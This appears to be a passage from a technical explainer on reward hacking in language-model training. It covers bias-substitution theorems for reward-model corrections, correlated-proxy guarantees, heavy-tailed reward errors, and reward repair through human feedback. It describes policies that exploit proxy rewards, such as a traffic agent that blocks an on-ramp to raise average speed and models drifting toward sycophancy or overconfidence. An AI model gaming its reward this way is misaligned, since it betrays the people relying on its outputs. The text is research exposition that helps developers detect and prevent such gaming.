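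Some evidence suggests that the reward model had other exploitable faults. In an independent audit that the team cites, it rewarded 10 of 17 tested features that a stronger language model rated poorly, including triple spaces between words and invented supporting details. Another group had trained three larger models with the same kind of length penalty but a different reward model. Late in training, these models gave worse answers and began to refuse too often.

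Sycophancy was another likely side effect. The team analyzed 14,375 replies from eight language models to Reddit posts about conflicts in which other users had judged the poster to be at fault. Replies that endorsed the poster's behavior were on average 125 characters shorter than those that did not, after accounting for the model and the post. A length penalty could therefore favor sycophantic replies. The sycophancy test found no significant change, but each rate in the table's last row is uncertain by about six points, and the test measured whether the model gave in to a challenge, not whether it endorsed bad behavior.

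### Reliance, corrections and their outcomes

To discuss such results generally, Lamparth and colleagues first define how much a reward relies on a feature. They fit the reward model's scores on validation data with a weighted sum of features, such as length, confidence and quality. The reliance on length is the weight that length receives in this fit. A correction aimed at one feature reduces that weight, and the simplest version subtracts it:

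$$r'(x,y)=r(x,y)-g_{\text{length}}\cdot\text{length}(y)$$

On the same validation data, the corrected score's reliance on length is exactly zero and its reliance on every other feature is unchanged, so the correction always succeeds by this measure. The penalty in the training experiment has the same form, but the team chose its weight instead of estimating it.

Whether the correction helps depends on the policies it produces. The definitions compare two policies, one optimized against the original reward and the other against the corrected reward, on average true quality and on the average of each other suspect feature.

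| Outcome | True quality | Other suspect features |
|---|---|---|
| Success | Rises | No change |
| Success with side effects | Rises | At least one changes |
| Bias substitution | Falls or stays the same | At least one changes |
| Overcorrection | Falls | No change |

If neither quality nor any other suspect feature changes, the correction had no relevant effect. The run with λ = 8 counts as bias substitution if we use trivia accuracy as a proxy for true quality and treat confidence as a suspect feature.

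Overcorrection can happen because the correction is too strong, in which case a weaker one would help, or because the feature carries useful information, in which case any amount of correction can do harm. A developer can tell which by trying several strengths and measuring the quality of the resulting policies.

### Four policies with identical validation results

In their impossibility theorem, Lamparth and colleagues prove that the same correction to the same reward model can have four different outcomes, depending only on the reference policy, while every score a developer could compute from validation data stays the same. These scores include held-out accuracy, accuracy on pairs matched for style, and the correlation between reward and length. The result holds even if the developer knows the true quality of every validation answer.

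A version of their proof with simple numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose we measure each answer's length L, confidence C and quality Q in standard deviations from the average, and the reward model's score is

$$r = L + C + Q$$

Only quality (Q) matters, so length and confidence (C) are both spurious. In the validation data, the three features are normally distributed and unrelated. The developer notices the reliance on length and subtracts the length term, leaving r′ = C + Q.

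The validation results are excellent. Reliance on length drops from 1 to 0. Quality accounts for half of the variation in the corrected score, up from a third in the original, so accuracy on pairs rises from 69.6 to 75 percent. None of these results depends on the reference policy.

Now suppose the developer optimizes a policy against each reward. The reference policy's answers also have normally distributed features, with averages of zero, but the features may be correlated. Substituting a normal distribution into the closed form for the optimal policy gives another normal distribution with the same correlations and new averages:

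$$\text{average of feature } k=\frac{1}{\beta}\sum_j c_j\,\mathrm{cov}(k,j)$$

Here $c_j$ is the weight of feature j in the reward. Rewarding one feature therefore also moves every feature correlated with it. The next table uses β = 1 and four reference policies in which confidence and quality are uncorrelated. Each arrow goes from the average under the original reward to the average under the corrected reward.

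| Correlation of length with confidence | Correlation of length with quality | Average confidence | Average quality | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 1.0 → 1.0 | 0.5 → 1.0 | Success |
| −0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 → 1.0 | 0.5 → 1.0 | Success with side effects |
| −0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 → 1.0 | 1.5 → 1.0 | Bias substitution |
| 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 → 1.0 | 1.5 → 1.0 | Overcorrection |

In the third row, longer answers tend to be better and less confident. The original reward therefore raises quality by 1 directly and by another 0.5 through length. It also raises confidence by 1 directly but lowers it by 0.5 through length. Removing the reward for length removes both indirect effects, so quality falls and confidence rises, as in the training experiment.

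Checking that the correction shortens the policy's answers would not help either. Average length falls by exactly one standard deviation in all four rows.

The theorem still applies even with more validation data, or new test categories for sycophancy and formatting, as long as the answers come from a fixed source unrelated to the policy. Each additional score would be the same in all four rows. The original proof uses slightly different correlations and cuts off extreme values to keep rewards bounded, but the argument is the same.

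### Effects of scale and of the choice of validation data

A correction usually also changes the spread of the scores. In the example, the standard deviation of scores on validation data falls from 1.73 to 1.41, so part of any change in the policy may come from weaker optimization at the same β.

Multiplying the corrected scores by 1.22 restores the original spread and makes average confidence and quality under the corrected reward 1.22 instead of 1.0 in every row. The correction now raises confidence in the first row from 1.0 to 1.22, so that row becomes a success with side effects. Quality still falls in the last two rows. Lamparth and colleagues advise developers to report the spread before and after a correction, so that others can separate the two effects.

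The choice of validation data can also change the correction. In another of the team's examples, simulated labelers preferred longer answers when answers were long and shorter ones when they were short. The estimated reliance on length was 1.0 on one validation set and −1.4 on another, where the average answer was 1.5 standard deviations shorter. Correcting for the negative estimate added a reward for length. The team predicted that, with the same reference policy, the first correction would lower true quality by 0.10 and the second would raise it by 0.14. Simulations with 100,000 comparisons each matched these predictions.

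### Which evidence would be enough

A second theorem shows that the developer can distinguish the outcomes by measuring the average true quality and the average of each suspect feature for both optimized policies, one trained with the original reward and one with the corrected reward. The proof is short because these averages define the outcomes, but the theorem is useful in practice as a list of what to measure. In the numerical example, measuring confidence and quality in the two policies' answers would show which row gives the correct outcome.

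True quality is the hardest of these to measure. Developers can have people judge a sample of the policy's answers, or use questions with known answers, but a poorly chosen test can hide the problem. If Lamparth and colleagues had measured quality by multiple-choice accuracy, the strongest penalty would have looked harmless.

The developer also has to list the suspect features in advance. According to the team, passing certifies only "no substitution within the measured panel". If the list contains length, confidence and sycophancy, the policy may still have learned to invent supporting details. Correcting all the listed features at once has the same limit. In the numerical example, subtracting both length and confidence would leave only quality, but only because the example has no other spurious features.

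Comparing averages misses changes that cancel out. If a correction makes a model more confident on medical questions and less confident on legal ones by the same amount, its average confidence stays the same.

The developer estimates every average from a sample, so they have to decide what counts as a change. By default, the team counts any difference larger than its 95 percent margin of error. With 20 independent features and no real changes, this would still flag at least one feature 64 percent of the time. The team accepts these false alarms to avoid missing real substitutions. Small samples have wide margins, which make it easy to miss a real change. In the training experiment, for example, a shift of a few points in sycophancy would have gone undetected.

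### How far the impossibility result reaches

The theorem proves that misleading cases exist, but not that they are common. Its four reference policies were chosen to produce four outcomes, and for other policies a good validation result might usually mean a good outcome. The theorem also assumes that training reaches the optimal policy, which real training may not do.

A developer normally knows more than the theorem assumes, because they can test the reference policy. In the third row of the table, a developer who measured the length and quality of that policy's answers would find their correlation of 0.5 and see that removing the reward for length would lower quality. The theorem therefore applies most directly to public benchmarks, which give a reward model a single score regardless of which policy developers train with it.

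If the validation answers come from the reference policy, the developer can estimate the result of optimization without training. The closed form gives the factor by which each answer's probability will change, so the developer can weight each answer by that factor and average their quality. But this works only for mild optimization. In the numerical example with the corrected reward, 2,000 weighted answers are about as informative as 270 ordinary ones when β = 1. When β = 0.5, they are less informative than a single ordinary answer, because nearly all the weight falls on a few extreme answers.

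The theorem is about corrections, but the example is also relevant to uncorrected reward models. The original reward raises average quality by 0.5 with the first two reference policies and by 1.5 with the other two, despite identical validation results. If it gave length three times as much weight, the first two policies would end up 0.5 below their starting quality and the other two 2.5 above it, and the developer could not use any score from the validation data to predict which would happen.

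### Two published corrections put to use

To see whether such failures occur with real reward models, Lamparth and colleagues re-evaluated two length corrections on the five reward models that Fein and colleagues studied. One was the probe-based correction from that earlier study, which several of the same researchers worked on. The other, published by Huang and colleagues in 2025, fits a smooth curve that predicts a reward model's score from an answer's length, then subtracts the prediction from the score.

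Each reward model chose the best of 64 answers to each prompt, with and without each correction. The test used 512 general prompts and 807 math problems that were not used to fit the corrections.

On the general prompts, the curve-based correction reduced the average strength of the correlation between length and reward from 0.316 to 0.037 by the usual measure, which pools answers to different prompts. But best-of-n only compares answers to the same prompt. When the team calculated the correlation separately for each prompt, its average strength rose from 0.103 to 0.116 on the general prompts and from 0.076 to 0.096 on math problems. The two measures can differ because a question that calls for a long answer may also tend to receive high or low scores.

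The next table gives results for the general prompts. A win rate above 50 percent means that, after an adjustment for length, a judge preferred the answers chosen with the correction more often than those chosen without it.

| Reward model | Correlation within prompts, original | Correlation within prompts, curve-based | Win rate, curve-based | Win rate, probe-based |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 0.168 | 0.048 | 50.4% | 54.4% |
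| AllenAI-Llama-8B | −0.061 | −0.099 | 48.7% | 46.2% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.134 | −0.065 | 50.1% | 51.5% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 0.065 | −0.138 | 48.2% | 51.7% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 0.088 | −0.228 | 51.2% | 51.8% |

The curve-based correction made the choices significantly worse for two reward models and significantly better for two. It turned a preference for longer answers into a preference for shorter ones in three of the Skywork models. It also lowered accuracy on the math problems from 71.5 to 67.9 percent with AllenAI-Llama-8B. The probe-based correction improved the choices for four of the five reward models, but it too made the choices worse for AllenAI-Llama-8B.

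These results confirm that removing a correlation from pooled data does not guarantee better selection. The team did not measure other features of the chosen answers, so the failures could be due to overcorrection rather than bias substitution. Most of the effects are small, and the adjusted win rate still depends somewhat on length. The team also used one setting of the curve-based method for every reward model, as its inventors had, although tuning it for each might have helped. When Huang and colleagues trained policies on the corrected scores in their own tests, win rates were about 7 to 9.5 points higher than with the original scores.

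### Thirty published methods

Lamparth and colleagues then reviewed 30 published works on reducing such biases and found none with enough evidence to certify success. They divide the works into three groups:

- Five had at least one setting in which true quality fell. For two of these, the corrections described above, the evidence comes from the re-evaluation.
- Twelve found that the trained or filtered policy improved, but did not track a stated list of other suspect features.
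- Thirteen did not isolate the effect of the correction on the quality of a policy's answers, or did not measure it at all.

The first group includes some judgment calls. One paper added a length penalty to training, and in one setting the win rate on summaries fell from about 56 to 45 percent. The paper describes the change as not statistically significant, while Lamparth and colleagues estimate that it was significant. Each setting had only one training run, so the fall may partly reflect the choice of seed.

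A method that hasn't been certified may still have worked. One method in the second group trains the reward model on extra pairs that match prompts with answers to other prompts. It raised the policy's length-adjusted win rate from 33.5 to 52.5 percent and made answers shorter. That is good evidence that the policy improved, even though nobody knows whether it also became more confident or more flattering.

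Some newer methods target several biases at once. Li et al. (2026), in *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance*, used one that can handle nonlinear relations between features and reward. They report that it reduced length, sycophancy and format biases and improved trained policies on a range of benchmarks. The survey still places it in the third group because the published results do not separate the effect of reducing bias from a general improvement in performance.

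The survey's standard is demanding, and most of the 30 works appeared before anyone had proposed it. But by any standard, it matters that none of them measured how confident the policy's answers were, even though many corrected for length and earlier research had already found that reward models favor confident wording.

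## Guarantees that hold while a policy stays close to the tested data

Lamparth and colleagues proved that no one can tell from validation data alone what optimizing against a corrected reward will do. A developer can prove more by also measuring how far the optimized policy has moved from the one that produced the tested outputs. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) use this distance and the proxy's accuracy on the tested outputs to derive a lower bound on the change in true reward.

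### Correlation, gain and distance

Laidlaw and colleagues call a proxy r-correlated if its scores and the true reward have a correlation of r > 0 on the reference policy's outputs. On other outputs, the two may differ by any amount.

Write G for the rise in average true reward from the reference policy to the new one, and P for the rise in average proxy score. Each is in standard deviations of that quantity under the reference policy. The theorem is

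$$G\;\ge\;\frac{1}{r}\Big(P-\sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\Big)$$

The last term contains the chi-squared divergence, which measures how far the new policy has moved from the reference policy. It equals the average ratio of an output's new probability to its old one, taken over the new policy's outputs, minus one. It is 0 if the policies are identical and 9 if the new policy draws only on the top-scoring tenth of the reference policy's answers, because each of those becomes ten times as probable.

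If r is 1, the penalty is zero and the true gain is at least as large as the proxy gain. A lower r makes the penalty larger. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that the largest possible guarantee at a given distance shrinks as r falls, although the factor 1/r might suggest that a worse proxy can guarantee more.

The proof standardizes both rewards and subtracts r times the true reward from the proxy. On the reference policy's outputs, the remainder has mean 0 and variance 1 − r². By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a change of policy can shift the mean of any quantity by at most its standard deviation on those outputs times √χ². The remainder can therefore contribute at most √((1 − r²)χ²) to the proxy gain, and the rest must be r times the true gain.

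The theorem applies to any policy that produces only outputs the reference policy could also produce, regardless of training method. If the proxy gain is positive, the theorem guarantees an improvement whenever r > √(1 − P²/χ²).

In-distribution validation can put a lower bound on r, the correlation between the proxy and the true reward. If a reward model's mean squared error on the reference policy's outputs is at most 10 percent of the variance of the true reward, r is at least 0.9. But developers usually test reward models on rankings, and ranking accuracy doesn't determine r without further assumptions. If the proxy and the true reward are jointly normal, an r of 0.9 means the proxy ranks 86 percent of pairs correctly, and an r of 0.7 means 75 percent. A correct ranking here is one that matches the true reward, not the labels, which may measure something else.

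### Faster traffic and blocked on-ramps

One of the paper's experiments simulates cars, a few of them autonomous, merging onto a highway. The true reward is higher when commutes are shorter, and the proxy is average speed. As long as the autonomous cars drive roughly as people do, higher speeds go with shorter commutes. But a policy trained only to maximize average speed stops an autonomous car on the on-ramp. Cars already on the highway then move quickly because nobody merges, while those on the ramp wait indefinitely.

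The table gives the median true reward over five training runs, in thousands. Values closer to zero are better.

| Policy | True reward |
|---|---|
| Reference policy, imitating human drivers | −2.28 |
| Trained for speed, no constraint | −57.38 |
| Trained for speed, chi-squared penalty | −1.15 |
| Trained for speed, KL penalty on actions | −1.33 |
| Trained on the true reward | −0.93 |

People almost never stop on a ramp indefinitely, so the chi-squared penalty for this strategy is large. But the researchers chose the strength of each penalty by looking at the true reward, which a developer couldn't do. With a chi-squared penalty a quarter as strong, the result was −54.35, nearly as bad as with no constraint.

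The theorem suggests a penalty strength of √(1 − r²) times the proxy's standard deviation. A developer who knows only that r is positive can use the full standard deviation, which is enough for any r. In the traffic simulation this gave −1.85, about 38 percent of the improvement from the best setting.

For agents that act over many steps, the divergence has to measure differences in the situations they reach as well as in their actions. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, a policy that gave slightly less insulin at each step stayed close to the reference policy's actions, but the patient's blood glucose went far outside the healthy range. The best KL penalty on actions gave a true reward of −73.4 thousand, slightly worse than the reference policy's −72.6 thousand. A chi-squared penalty on situations and actions together gave −47.6 thousand. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that a penalty on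 differences in actions alone can't guarantee improvement in general. For a chatbot that answers one prompt at a time, the divergence in actions is the same as the divergence in situations and actions together.

### The guarantee for best-of-n

Best-of-n is a convenient example because its divergence has an exact formula. If an answer outscores a share u of the reference policy's answers, best-of-n makes it nuⁿ⁻¹ times as probable. Averaging over the selected answers and subtracting one gives

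$$\chi^2=\frac{n^2}{2n-1}-1=\frac{(n-1)^2}{2n-1}$$

If proxy scores are normally distributed with the same mean and spread for every prompt, the proxy gain is the expected maximum of n draws from a standard normal distribution. The next table gives the theorem's guaranteed gains under this assumption, in standard deviations of true reward.

| n | Proxy gain | Chi-squared | Guaranteed gain, r = 0.9 | Guaranteed gain, r = 0.7 | r needed to guarantee any gain |
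|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.03 | 1.29 | 0.59 | 0.31 | 0.42 |
| 16 | 1.77 | 7.26 | 0.66 | −0.23 | 0.76 |
| 64 | 2.34 | 31.25 | −0.10 | −2.35 | 0.91 |

At r = 0.9, the guaranteed gain peaks at about 0.71 near n = 10 and disappears just below n = 60. At r = 0.7, it disappears at n = 12.

Where the table shows a negative number, the correlation and the distance are no longer enough to rule out harm, but selection need not cause harm. For example, if proxy and true reward are jointly normal, the true gain is r times the proxy gain. Best-of-64 would then raise true quality by 2.11 standard deviations at r = 0.9, and best-of-16 would raise it by 1.24 at r = 0.7.

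### What a KL penalty leaves open

Most developers limit KL divergence instead. Because KL uses the logarithm of each probability ratio, a policy can produce a rare output much more often with only a small increase in KL. Raising the frequency of a one-in-a-million answer to one in a hundred gives a KL divergence of only 0.08, compared with 1.84 for best-of-16. The same change gives a chi-squared divergence of 100, compared with 7.26 for best-of-16.

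*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) models the proxy score as true quality plus an error, and shows that whether this problem becomes serious depends on how quickly extreme errors become improbable. A distribution has a heavy tail if the probability of exceeding t falls more slowly than any exponential as t grows. A normal distribution has a light tail.

If the reference policy's scores have a heavy tail, then for any target average score and any KL limit above zero, some policy reaches the target within the limit. Raising the probability of scores above a high threshold t to c/t, with c fixed, produces such a policy. These answers add roughly c or more to the average score. Because the tail is heavy, the KL divergence from the reference policy approaches zero as t rises.

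Here is the approximate KL divergence that results from adding 10 points in this way when the original probability of exceeding t is t⁻³ (heavy-tailed) or e⁻ᵗ (light-tailed).

| Threshold | New probability of exceeding it | KL, heavy tail | KL, light tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in 100 | 0.15 | 9.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.0003 | 10.0 |

If the heavy tail comes from errors, the policy can get a very high proxy score while true quality stays the same. A limit on chi-squared divergence would exclude both heavy-tailed examples, where it is about 100,000 and 100 million.

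Kwa and colleagues also prove that if quality and error are independent and both have light tails, and quality has no upper limit, then weakening the KL penalty raises expected quality without limit. Independence is a demanding condition, and light tails alone are not enough. In one of their examples, the proxy makes large errors only on answers within one standard deviation of average quality. The highest scores go to mediocre answers that the proxy overrates, so even the strictest selection can't raise average quality by more than one standard deviation.

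The team looked for heavy tails in the scores of two reward models, one based on the 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia and the 7-billion-parameter Starling. Starling's scores for 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model were roughly normal, as were the Pythia model's scores for 30,000 strings of random tokens. It was unclear whether Starling's scores for random strings were heavy-tailed. The team also searched for strings that Starling scores unusually highly. The best one scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33, but the Llama model was extremely unlikely to write it. A policy that gave this string as 1 percent of its answers would have a KL divergence of 13.35 from the Llama model, and its average score would be only about 0.02 higher.

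These results suggest that the errors also have light tails, but they cover only two fairly small models and a tiny share of possible strings. They don't show whether the errors are independent of quality, and Kwa and colleagues think overoptimization happens because they are dependent.

A tuned KL penalty can still work well. In Laidlaw and colleagues' language-model experiment, which used a larger reward model as a proxy for the true reward, the reference policy scored 16.37 on average. The best KL penalty raised this to 16.81 and the best chi-squared penalty to 16.94, but the KL results were less reliable. When GPT-4o mini compared the trained policies' answers with the reference policy's, it preferred the chi-squared policies' answers 52 to 54 percent of the time across five runs, and the KL policies' answers 12 to 54 percent of the time.

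### Training against the worst consistent reward

Many true rewards can have the same correlation with a proxy. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, train the policy to do as well as possible under the worst of them. In the notation used above, the true gain under that reward is

$$G_{\text{worst}}=rP-\sqrt{(1-r^2)\,(\chi^2-P^2)}$$

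This is the exact worst case, so it is never lower than Laidlaw and colleagues' bound. For best-of-16 at r = 0.9, it raises the guaranteed gain from 0.66 to 0.70. But for any positive proxy gain, both bounds reach zero at the same point, so the new one doesn't certify an improvement for any additional policies.

The method also identifies the worst true reward consistent with a given correlation. For best-of-64 at r = 0.9 with normal scores, true quality would rise with the proxy score until that score was about 1.6 standard deviations above average, then fall steeply. The top-scoring 1 percent of answers would be worse than average. The correlation on the reference policy's outputs would still be 0.9, yet selection would lower true quality by 0.10 standard deviations. This resembles the rare flaw that best-of-64 made common.

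Liu and colleagues tested their method in the traffic and diabetes simulations, a pandemic simulation, and a small game about watering tomatoes. The last column of the table gives the worst-case gain over the reference policy, in standard deviations of true reward.

| Task | Assumed r | True reward, reference policy | True reward, Laidlaw and colleagues' method | True reward, worst-case training | Worst-case gain |
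|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | 0.3 | −1,004 | −666 | −750 | −268 |
| Pandemic | 0.7 | −12.01 | −12.84 | −11.01 | −63 |
| Diabetes (thousands) | 0.9 | −79.7 | −49.7 | −48.2 | −1.7 |
| Tomatoes | 0.4 | 5.96 | 9.10 | 8.24 | −1.4 |

Worst-case training improved the true reward in all four tasks, but it did not certify an improvement in any of them. The reference policy has a worst-case gain of zero, so a perfect optimizer would never have gone below zero. The method uses a neural network to estimate how much more probable each situation and action has become, and errors in those estimates may explain part of the shortfall. The worst-case figures also leave out situations that the reference policy never reached, where the correlation doesn't constrain the true reward.

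Even so, the worst cases were much less severe than with Laidlaw and colleagues' method, which had a worst-case gain of about −51,000 in the traffic task at the same assumed correlation. Their method achieved a higher true reward there, but its developers had used the true reward to choose the penalty.

A certificate also requires a justified value of r. Liu and colleagues tried several values and kept the one that gave the best worst-case result, which is not evidence of how closely the proxy follows the true reward. As a better approach, they suggest collecting true rewards for a sample of the reference policy's outputs and using the lower end of the confidence interval for r. If 2,000 independently rated answers gave a correlation of 0.9, the lower end would be 0.891, and the original bound for best-of-16 would fall from 0.66 to 0.61. This interval assumes roughly normal data and could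 be too narrow if the proxy fails only on its highest-scoring answers, since the top 1 percent of the sample is only 20 answers.

### New judgments on the policy's own outputs

Developers can also collect new data wherever the policy goes, instead of keeping the policy near old data. In *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025) start with a human-written proxy reward and correct it in rounds. In each round, they train a policy on the current reward and ask whether a behavior from that policy is better or worse than one from a reference policy. They then fit a correction to the proxy using all the answers so far.

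In the traffic example, a person would compare a blocked ramp with ordinary driving. The proxy scores the blocked ramp higher and the person would not, so the first round would expose the error. Nobody would have to suspect the error in advance, because optimizing the proxy would have led to the blocked ramp.

The correction could lower the score of the blocked ramp or raise the score of ordinary driving. The method is biased toward lowering the score of the worse behavior, because a proxy usually fails by scoring some exploit too highly. It is also designed to leave the proxy unchanged where the proxy already agrees with the person. In experiments by Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues on standard reward-hacking tasks, the method needed far fewer comparisons than methods that learn a reward from scratch. A formula generated the preferences in these experiments, so the results don't show how well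 the method works when people make systematic mistakes.

The theorem bounds regret, the total shortfall from the best possible policy over all rounds. For a version of the method with extra exploration, regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, so the average shortfall approaches zero, but this doesn't certify the policy from any particular round. The proof assumes a finite set of situations and actions, and a true reward that is a weighted sum of known features.

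A developer can still certify a single policy by testing fresh answers from it. This requires people who can recognise the better answer, but not r or a limit on divergence. At 2,000 comparisons per test, testing after each of ten rounds of training would take 20,000 comparisons. For 95 percent confidence in all ten results together, the developer would also have to widen Hoeffding's margin from 3.0 to 3.9 percentage points.

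### The price of staying close

The correlation bound covers every policy within a given distance of the reference policy, including policies that nobody has trained yet. It can therefore still hold after a round of training, without new labels, if the reward model, the prompts and the reference policy stay the same. But each round moves the policy further from the reference. Choosing the best of 16 answers that are each already the best of 16 is equivalent to best-of-256. This raises chi-squared from about 7 to 127, and the correlation needed to guarantee any gain from 0.76 to 0.97.

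The developer could instead make the best-of-16 policy the new reference policy and measure the correlation r again. That requires new ratings, and r will probably be lower because the selected answers all have high proxy scores, which vary less. If proxy and true reward are jointly normal, r falls from 0.9 to about 0.75, which is roughly the minimum for any guarantee on another round of best-of-16.

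A developer who insists on a guarantee may also give up real improvements. At r = 0.9, a developer who wants the largest guaranteed gain would stop near n = 10. In the jointly normal case, that selection raises true quality by about 1.4 standard deviations, compared with 2.1 for best-of-64. Laidlaw and colleagues also construct tasks in which a better policy earns more proxy reward and more true reward, but the bound never rises above zero.

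The restriction is most severe when training is meant to teach something new. Suppose the reference policy solves a hard problem once in a million attempts, and training produces a policy that gives that same solution every time. The square root of chi-squared is then about 1,000. At r = 0.9, the theorem guarantees improvement only if the proxy gain exceeds 436 standard deviations. A reward model whose scores are roughly normal will never produce such a gain, even if the solution is correct. If the reference policy could never have produced the solution, the theorem doesn't apply.
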